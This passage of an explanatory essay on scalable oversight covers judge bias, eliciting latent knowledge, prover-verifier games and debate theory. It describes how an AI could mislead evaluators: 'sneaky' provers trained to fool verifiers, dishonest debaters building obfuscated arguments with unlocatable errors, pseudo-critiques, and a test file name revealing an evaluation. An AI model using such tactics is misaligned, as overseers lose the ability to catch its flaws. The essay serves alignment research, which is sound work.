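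The researchers asked 39 models 8,707 questions from 14 subjects. Each model answered the questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the others. Nine models then judged whether the written answers were right or wrong, without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate judges resemble accurate models. But when the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the evaluated models, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51%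 to 41%).

A judge is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. This is a serious problem for an assistant built from the policy, since few models could be more similar to the policy than a copy of it. It also affects assistants from other developers, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, the best available assistants will be increasingly likely to miss the policy's mistakes for the same reasons the policy made them.

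The judges in these experiments decided on their own, and a copy asked specifically to find flaws might do better. A model may also know enough to recognise a mistake but miss it in its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes 2025 research in which models corrected errors in text from other sources but left identical errors in their own outputs. If models miss these errors because the work is their own, developers may be able to reduce the problem by presenting the policy's work as someone else's. This may not always work, because some models can recognise their own writing. Models also tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes most of what they write.

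Recent studies differ on how strongly models favour their own work or that of related models. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a judge from Anthropic's Claude family with one from OpenAI's GPT family. On a seven-point scale, the Claude judge gave higher scores than the GPT judge, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

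But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), several capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred other models' outputs to their own. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI judges decided whether AI-written reviews of scientific papers had caught errors that the researchers had planted. The judges didn't favour reviewers from their own model family by enough to inflate the results.

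Favouritism is easier to correct than a shared blind spot. If a judge adds the same bonus to everything from its own family, researchers can estimate the bonus and subtract it. But if every judge overlooks the same error, comparing their verdicts won't reveal it. The peer-review judges only had to recognise a known error when a review mentioned it, so the fairness of their verdicts doesn't show that the reviewers could find errors that their own family tends to make.

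### Choosing between a copy and a different model

A different model is more likely to catch what the policy misses, but it may be less capable. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and an assistant objects whenever its own answer would differ. An assistant closely related to the policy is also right 90% of the time and shares half of the policy's mistakes. It catches 50 of the policy's 100 mistakes and wrongly objects to 50 correct answers. Another assistant is right only 80% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the policy's. It catches 80 mistakes and wrongly objects to 180 correct answers.

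The second assistant is better, despite being less capable, if people can easily check which objections are right. Otherwise it may do more harm than good, since more than two-thirds of its objections are wrong.

Suppose the policy improves until it is right 99% of the time, and the second assistant stays the same. The assistant now catches eight of the ten remaining mistakes but wrongly objects to 198 correct answers. A close relative of the policy that had improved with it and still shared half of its mistakes would catch only five, but would wrongly object to just five correct answers. So a different model can make up for being somewhat weaker than the policy, but it becomes harder to use if the policy improves and it doesn't.

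There is some evidence that the assistant needs to improve together with the policy. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as critics and left them unchanged while the solver trained. This worked no better than training without a critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The experiments don't show whether the critics failed because they lacked knowledge or because they hadn't been trained to convince the judge.

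Other evidence favours building the assistant from a model other than the policy. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two were less alike, which suggests that a weaker model can have knowledge that a stronger one lacks.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so developers who try to get both advantages by using equally capable models from several companies may not succeed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantial overlap in the errors of more than 350 language models, including models from different providers. Averaging several judges' verdicts can't remove an error that they all make. Developers would have to measure how much an assistant's mistakes overlap with the policy's on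 problems with known answers, and repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

How people combine the assistants also matters. If three assistants vote on whether an answer is sound, two that share the policy's blind spot will outvote the one that doesn't. If each submits critiques instead, a person needs only one valid critique to reject the answer. Adding a different model to a copy of the policy can then only increase the number of flaws the assistants raise, although people will spend more time on objections that turn out to be wrong.

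## The limit set by what evaluators can verify

An assistant's critique reliably improves an evaluator's verdict only if the evaluator can confirm it. Without confirmation, even a clear description of a real flaw may not help. Suppose an assistant correctly warns that a new drug will damage patients' livers after fifteen years. The evaluator should reject the drug, but a mistaken assistant could give the same warning about a safe one. An evaluator who can't tell these cases apart has to treat them alike. Heeding every such warning would mean rejecting safe drugs, and ignoring every one would make the assistant useless.

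The evaluator could instead go by the assistant's record, but an assistant whose checkable critiques have been true 90% of the time may be less accurate about things nobody can check. Training can make this worse, because an assistant that is rewarded when people accept its critiques is also rewarded for false ones that nobody catches.

In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Daniel Filan worried that AI assistants might learn to write "pseudo-critiques" that merely sound good, and that people working with them might then get better at picking out more such critiques. Leike agreed that this was a key problem and proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it takes to get its work past the assisted evaluators.

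### Three kinds of flaw

The flaws in a policy's work fall into three groups:

- **Verifiable flaws**, which the assistant can state and the evaluator can confirm, like the bug in the file-opening code.
- **Unverifiable flaws**, which the assistant can state but the evaluator can't confirm, like the liver damage.
- **Unstatable flaws**, which the assistant can't put into words, either because it hasn't noticed them or because it can't explain what it has noticed (the discriminator–critique gap).

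People also have knowledge they can't explain. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of faces. Most people recognise a friend at once but would struggle to say how they know it isn't someone similar. A model might likewise tell dangerous molecules from safe ones without being able to explain how.

Whether a flaw can be verified depends on who is judging. Leike told Filan about preliminary experiments in which people who couldn't code looked for problems in code with an assistant's help, but didn't even know what to ask. They may be unable to verify a bug that a programmer could confirm in a minute.

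Suppose a policy's work contains 100 flaws: 60 verifiable, 25 unverifiable and 15 unstatable. Training on assisted verdicts removes 90% of the verifiable flaws and none of the others. These numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of flaw | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 60 | 6 |
| Unverifiable | 25 | 25 |
| Unstatable | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The number of flaws the evaluators can see has fallen by 90%, from 60 to 6, but the total has fallen by only 54%, from 100 to 46. The evaluators can't see the other 40. Even if the assistant removed 99% of the verifiable flaws, about 41 flaws would remain in total. Learning to state all 15 of the flaws it currently can't state would help only if the evaluators could confirm them.

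The example assumes that training doesn't affect the invisible flaws. Training might reduce them by making the policy more careful, if the same carelessness causes both visible and invisible flaws. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike advises against relying on this kind of spillover, because developers who aren't evaluating the work can't tell when it stops.

Training might also add invisible flaws, since it rewards mistakes that evaluators miss. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an AI system doing research might put a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers might not think to look for this, but they could confirm it as soon as an assistant pointed it out.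 Models can also pick up much subtler clues, such as who wrote a text, and reviewers would find it much harder to confirm that one of these had revealed the test.

### Why equally capable help may not be enough

Leike's discussion of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know when people can't check the answers, includes the example of a policy that designs drugs but can't explain its predictions. A copy of the policy couldn't explain them either, so the obvious remedy is an assistant that is as good at explaining biology as the policy is at predicting it.

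Christiano and colleagues give a reason to doubt that developers could build one at a reasonable cost. Training improves a network's predictions through a long series of small adjustments, none of which has to make sense to a person. People come to understand the world by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and arguing about the results. AI assistants could speed this up enormously, but the two processes may still not produce the same knowledge for the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Training the second could easily take far more computing power.

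This argument assumes that methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling work, so that the assistants are honest and do their best. Even then, the assistants may be unable to explain everything that the policy has learned to predict.

People might not need the explanation, though, if they could trust the system to give a truthful yes or no on whether the drug will harm patients. Christiano and colleagues study this possibility with a thought experiment about a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences by predicting what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but in others a thief takes it and leaves the camera showing a fake. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the system must have worked out that the diamond would be gone, so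 the owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is safe.

They could train the system to answer questions by starting with simple break-ins, where people know what happened. But two quite different ways of answering would fit that training equally well:

- A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out about the diamond.
- A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the plan and the video.

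The two give different answers only when people misjudge. If the training data contain any human mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces them. In the drug case, a human simulator would call the drug safe whenever the trial results would convince a person that it was.

Rewarding correct answers can't separate a direct translator from a human simulator, because both give the same answers in training. Developers would have to favour the direct translator on some other basis, such as how the network computes its answers. Penalising long computations could help, because a human simulator has to work through a person's whole train of thought, while a direct translator can look up something the system already knows. But if the system represents the world in a very large and unfamiliar way, translating could take longer than simulating. Christiano and colleagues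 found a possible counterexample to each method they considered, but still thought some were promising. Christiano put the chance that any method works in the worst case at about 50%.

Another approach is to read the system's knowledge from its internal activity rather than from its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes experiments on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This is encouraging, but the researchers could tell that the classifiers worked because they knew the right answers. With the drug, nobody could tell whether a classifier had found the system's knowledge of patients' health or its prediction of what doctors would believe.

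### Rejecting whatever lacks evidence

Leike replies that evaluators don't have to settle such questions, because they can reject any work that depends on a claim the policy can't support with evidence a person can accept. His example is code that relies on an unsupported claim that a number is prime. Similarly, an evaluator who can't confirm that a drug damages the liver can still see that nobody has shown it doesn't. The rule applies whether the policy is honestly relying on a hunch or trying to hide a flaw.

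Evidence short of a proof can be enough. Leike points out that people could accept a number as prime because it passed a statistical test, once someone had explained how the test works. In one common test, a number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is below one in a trillion. The rule becomes a drawback when a policy is reliably right about something but no such test is available.

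Evaluators also have to know what evidence to ask for. For example, if nobody suspects that a drug reacts badly with grapefruit, nobody will ask for evidence that it doesn't.

The rule also rejects good work when the policy can't give acceptable evidence for it. Suppose a policy designs 100 drugs, of which 80 are good, and can give acceptable evidence for 40 of the good ones and none of the bad ones. The rule rejects all 20 bad drugs, but also half of the good ones. If a better policy designs 95 good drugs and can still support only 40, the rule rejects 58% of the good ones. So even if the rule keeps verdicts safe as the policy improves, people may get a smaller and smaller share of the benefit.

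Researchers call what developers give up to make a system safer an alignment tax. Here, people might have to run much slower code or do the task themselves. Leike told Filan that whether developers can accept the tax depends on competition. A company whose chatbot is safer but much less capable will struggle to sell it. An AI system that does safety research inside a company doesn't have to compete in a market, and the alternative is hiring more researchers, which is slow. The company can discard much of the system's work and still benefit.

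The cost is hardest to bear when rivals can profit from unsupported work and their customers can't see the extra risk, as with nutritional supplements. Regulation can help by requiring every company to bear it. Drug companies spend heavily on trials, but a company that runs them isn't at a disadvantage if its competitors have to run them too. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this kind of restraint, because they fear that if systems with incomprehensible plans turn out to be much more effective, somebody will deploy one despite everyone's best efforts. They therefore look for a method that takes only slightly more computing power than training the system without safeguards.

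Safety research isn't completely protected from competition either. If a company needs a result before a rival releases a dangerous model, every rejected piece of work causes delay. Bowkis and colleagues add that methods for controlling far more capable systems may depend on arguments no person can follow. The rule would then reject the research that people most need. Leike's more modest aim is an AI system that makes more progress on safety than people can make alone, which it could achieve with only the part of its work that people can check.

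### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to make more flaws verifiable. One way is to train the policy to write work that is easier to check. In the example with 100 flaws, if 10 of the 25 unverifiable flaws became verifiable, the same training would leave 37 flaws instead of 46.

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, began by showing that ordinary training can make a model's solutions harder for people to check. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually turned into near gibberish that still ended in the right answer. People became slower and less accurate at judging them.

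The researchers then tried a different method, which they repeated over several rounds:

1. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They trained the larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did.
3. They trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the prover's latest solutions, so that it learned to catch the tricks that had fooled the previous one.

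The method aims for two properties. *Completeness* means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can write. Neither a model nor a person will achieve these perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for improvement from round to round, and found that the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

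They also tested whether solutions that a small model could check were easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and more often correct. In an earlier pilot with ten people, the sneaky prover's solutions became harder to catch. However, participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

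The clearer solutions were less often correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested avoiding this "legibility tax" by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for readers.

Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They first trained a solver to get the right answer, then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and it was rewarded for a convincing solution only if that answer was correct. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover they trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3% of the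 time. Kim and Lee saw the solutions become shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people could judge them more accurately.

So the loss of accuracy may be avoidable, at least on easy mathematics. It is less clear how far the method can raise the limit on what people can verify. The contractors could probably have solved most of these problems with more time, so the experiment shows that clearer writing helps people in a hurry, but not whether it helps people judge work beyond their ability. Both studies also used known answers to decide which solutions to reward. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way will also write clearly on problems without known answers, but they didn't test this.

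Training also worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and the solutions were poor. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work at all. The ratios don't carry over to people, but if people can also be too weak to check a model's work, a method that works for today's policy could fail for a much stronger one, because people don't improve along with it.

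A translator also needs something to translate. If the drug-designing policy has no reasons that a person could check, better writing won't supply them.

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

Developers could also teach the evaluators instead of changing the policy's work. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas that the game-playing system AlphaZero uses but people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it could discover ideas that people had missed in centuries of play.

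The researchers assumed that each idea corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They searched for directions that could explain why AlphaZero chose one line of play over another, preferring those that involved as few parts of the network as possible. They then kept only the ideas that were new and teachable. An idea counted as new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and as teachable if another AI system that didn't know it could learn and use it.

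They turned the surviving ideas into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying examples, all four found more of AlphaZero's moves than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

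This is evidence that people can learn some ideas that are hard for them to discover. An evaluator who had learned such an idea could confirm critiques that depend on it. But Schut and colleagues chose ideas that another AI system could learn and tested them on four of the people most likely to understand them. The results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, or whether an ordinary club player could learn any of it. The search would also have missed ideas that don't correspond to a single direction in the network.

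The grandmasters also had good reason to trust AlphaZero, since chess programs had been beating the best players for years. Learning to choose its moves was therefore a reasonable measure of learning to choose good ones. Evaluators who learn from the policy they are supposed to judge don't have that assurance. If they learn a mistaken idea about the liver from the drug-designing policy, they will approve its mistakes with more confidence than before. To prevent this, they would need to test the idea against something other than the policy's judgement, such as patients' health.

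## Whether long arguments can be reduced to steps a person can check

Some flaws are hard to confirm only because the argument that exposes them is long. An evaluator who can't follow the whole argument may still be able to follow any one step. If two AI systems narrow their dispute to a single step, the evaluator only has to check that step.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function line by line to show that it doesn't. The second disputes a line that calls a library, and the first quotes the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly look up which version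 it runs without reading the rest of the change.

### What the theory of debate proves

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they also proved a theorem about how far this narrowing can go. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI proponent states how many primes there are below 2^40, which is about a trillion. The judge can't test a trillion numbers, but a challenger can help:

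1. The proponent says how many of the primes lie in each half of the range.
2. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too.
3. The challenger picks a half whose count is wrong, and the proponent splits that half in the same way.
4. After 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

A proponent who gives the true total can't lose, and one who gives a false total loses if the challenger always picks correctly. By the end, the judge has done 40 additions and tested one number.

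Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, a very large class, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both played perfectly. A judge is polynomial-time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

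The proof is short. Let H be the judge's checking procedure, which gives 1 if the judge accepts the proponent's case on question q. If only the proponent speaks, the judge can settle problems where some statement x makes H(q, x) = 1, which is the class NP. If a challenger may reply with y, the proponent needs an x that survives every possible y. With more rounds, the condition for the proponent to win becomes

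∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The proponent can force a win if it has an opening statement that lets it answer whatever the challenger replies, and so on in each round until the judge accepts. By a standard result, every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game of this kind, in which the proponent can force a win exactly when the answer to the problem is "yes".

The theorem assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the question has a precise definition. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter because, in the prime-counting debate, a challenger with limited computing power might know that the total is wrong but not which half contains the error.

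### Arguments with an error nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people on physics problems, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. It reports that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

The standard illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A statistical test can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest proponent claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so the proponent splits that range into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor.

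Nine of the ten claims are true. The challenger knows from the test that one is false, but identifying it in every round would amount to factoring the number, and RSA encryption relies on how hard that is. A challenger who guesses has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right range, then has to guess again when the proponent splits that range into ten. After six rounds, the chance of having guessed right every time is one in a million, so the judge almost always checks a true claim.

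The challenger can object that the test proves there is an error somewhere in the proponent's argument. But the proponent can reply that there is an error somewhere in the mathematical proof that the test works. The judge then faces two long arguments, and any step that anyone checks in either one seems fine.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike answers that people can accept the test once someone has explained it, so nobody has to search for the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think the example would defeat debate either, because the challenger could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof. But both replies require a short, convincing reason for the right answer, and Leike accepts that some tasks may have none.

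The physics problems were more worrying, because Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every one they studied. They explain the method with an example from logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second. If A is false, it is the first, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. The debater can split each assertion in two in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and neither side knows which.

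Honest arguments can look much the same as dishonest ones. For some of their problems, Barnes and Christiano diagrammed less than half of the honest argument and already had around 30 claims. To favour the honest side, judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which is probably unrealistic. Experts may know the answer through intuition built by solving many problems. They can't pass that intuition on to a layperson in a debate, so they have to build a much longer argument than the one that convinced them.

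Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough that checking steps at random would probably find an error, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. In complexity terms, polynomial-time debaters can reliably settle only problems in a class called MA (roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers), which falls far short of the theorem's PSPACE.

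### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that the argument has to be short enough to write out, and ask how much of it a person needs to check. In the simplest version of their method, the proponent writes out every step, the challenger disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step.

This prevents obfuscation because an honest challenger can check every step and find the error. The dishonest proponent in the primality example would have to rule out each possible factor separately, and there are far too many to write down.

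The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. A person checking a legal contract, for instance, would read the same small number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The rules also allow questions to separate copies of each debater that can't communicate, which makes it harder to keep up a lie.

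A second version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system leaves out one study, predicting that three-quarters of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If the challenger disputes that prediction, human raters look at the study. The system wins if close to three-quarters of them see a clear flaw.

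In this version, the number of human judgements grows with K², where K measures how much a small shift in people's judgements could change the final answer. If the answer is sensitive to many judgements, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the method does not reduce the amount of human work.

The debaters also have to predict human judgements accurately, and there has to be a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. The drug-designing policy from the previous section cannot supply such an argument. Even when one exists, writing it may take a great deal of work. For code, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece works, including the parts that nobody disputes.

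### Letting the challenger be unsure

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids writing everything out. It doesn't require the challenger to find the error, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. The proponent becomes the prover and the challenger becomes the estimator:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer to the question is "yes".
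2. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.
4. At the last level, human judgement decides whether the remaining claim is true.

At each level the prover earns

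reward = w × s × (outcome − p),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and s is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Before the last level, a random draw from the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims decides this, so the estimator loses if its probabilities at one level contradict those at the next. The weight w grows from level to level, so that catching a lie late makes up for earlier losses. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

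In the primality example, exactly one of the ten claims is false. The estimator can't tell which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks one claim and challenges the 90% as too low. If the prover can't tell where the error is either, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain from the obfuscated argument is zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. Whatever strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that limits what it can gain from wrong answers, on average, and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. (An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed.)

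A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover. If all ten claims are true, the estimator can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is only ten points too low, but if the conclusion depends on all ten claims, the estimator can say that a true conclusion is certainly false.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be right has ρ = 10, the worst possible value for ten subclaims. Now suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

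Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With d levels, training needs roughly ρ^d debates before it gets a useful signal. For six levels, that is about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4 but a million if ρ is 10, which is no better than having the challenger guess among ten subclaims at each level.

If the prover has no stable argument for its answer, the method rejects the answer. This is safe, but it can exclude many correct answers. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that it solves the original examples. Ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated was always safe, and the hard part is recognising the honest ones.

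Training may also fail to find the estimator that the theorem describes. The proof constructs it using the correct answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to get one without them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play the two roles on reading-comprehension questions. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, but a model this small may have been too weak to play well.

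### Whether critiques of critiques are easier to judge

Debate theory assumes that a dispute eventually reaches a step that people can judge. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They reasoned that if judging an answer is easier than producing one, then judging a critique should be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique should be easier still.

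The researchers recruited 32 graduates and gave them up to 20 minutes per question on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first stage, people answered the question. At the second, other people read two answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the third, people did the same with two critiques. Two of the sets also had a fourth stage. The table shows how often people's answers were right. The last column shows the result of a vote among critiques that took about as much total work as one critique of critiques.

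| Questions | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and people usually became faster and more confident. At the fourth stage, accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics. But a critique of critiques beat the vote by at most four points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. Much of the improvement seems to come from pooling more people's work.

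Wen and colleagues then had people judge two AI models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on harder questions that the models answered better than people did. The models wrote the answers and critiques, and people did only the final stage. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points people were ahead of the AI work they were judging.

| Questions and model | People alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher |
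|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% (+7.0) | 56.3% (+8.6) | 54.7% (+3.9) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% (+5.5) | 70.3% (+8.6) | 65.6% (+1.6) |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% (+7.0) | 67.2% (+5.5) | 64.1% (−0.8) |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% (+1.6) | 64.1% (−1.6) | 71.9% (+3.9) |

People did far better with the AI than alone, but mostly because the AI's answers were already better than theirs. Their lead over the AI is a fairer measure of what their judgement added. In three of the four cases, both that lead and their accuracy fell at the highest level, though the hypothesis predicts that judging should keep getting easier. The differences of a few questions are too small to refute the hypothesis, but they give little support for adding more levels.

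AI models gained less from the method when they did every stage themselves. When a 14-billion-parameter model judged one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. This figure was 55.7% with critiques of critiques and 52.3% one level higher. When both answers were wrong, the model gave the right answer only 1.1% of the time. Current models are much stronger than these and may be better critics.

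These experiments don't test whether people can handle obfuscated arguments, because nobody in them was trying to mislead the judge. People at the higher levels could also read the question and everything written about it, whereas the judge of a debate over a very long argument would see only a small part of the argument.

### Deduction and judgement

The theory is most promising for deductive arguments, in which each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. A judge can sometimes check such a step without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. If the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on such checks, since both the judge and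 the other debater might miss a hidden flaw.

If a deductive argument is short enough to write out, doubly-efficient debate reduces the human work to a few checks, and a computer can check every step if the argument is formal. Longer proofs remain a problem for prover–estimator debate because a proof usually depends on every step, which makes it unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

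Many important questions don't break down into deductive steps. To decide whether a new policy will reduce crime, people have to weigh many considerations. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works if the considerations can be added together, but may fail if they interact, for example because several studies share the same faulty data.

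Chance creates a similar difficulty. If an AI system predicts how an economy will develop, each step may depend partly on chance. A dishonest system could choose a plausible chance event at every step and arrive at an outcome that is extremely unlikely overall, and checking any single step wouldn't reveal this.

Some knowledge, like the ability to recognise a friend's face, has no steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between step-by-step reasoning and learning patterns from data, and debate focuses on checking the reasoning.

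Finally, debate can magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose a sound argument has 100 steps and people would judge 99 of them correctly. If they checked one step at random, they would go wrong only 1% of the time. But a dishonest challenger who can predict people's judgements will dispute the one step they get wrong, and win every time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether their results extend to judges who are wrong about some questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

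## Omissions, overall quality and distant consequences

A judge can be right about every step they check and still approve bad work, because some faults don't lie in any one step. Critiques usually identify a passage and explain what is wrong with it. CriticGPT, for example, attached each comment to a quotation from the answer it was reviewing. This approach works well for a bug in a single line of code, but less well for a missing safeguard, a plan whose parts don't fit together, or advice that does harm years later.

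### Noticing what isn't there

Critics find some omissions. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique objects that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Anyone can confirm this because the story names its king as Steve from Minecraft. People found more flaws when they had the model's critiques, with the largest increase in omissions and a smaller one in inaccuracies.

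The task made omissions fairly easy to find. The question fixed the topic, and the critic could compare the summary with the story.

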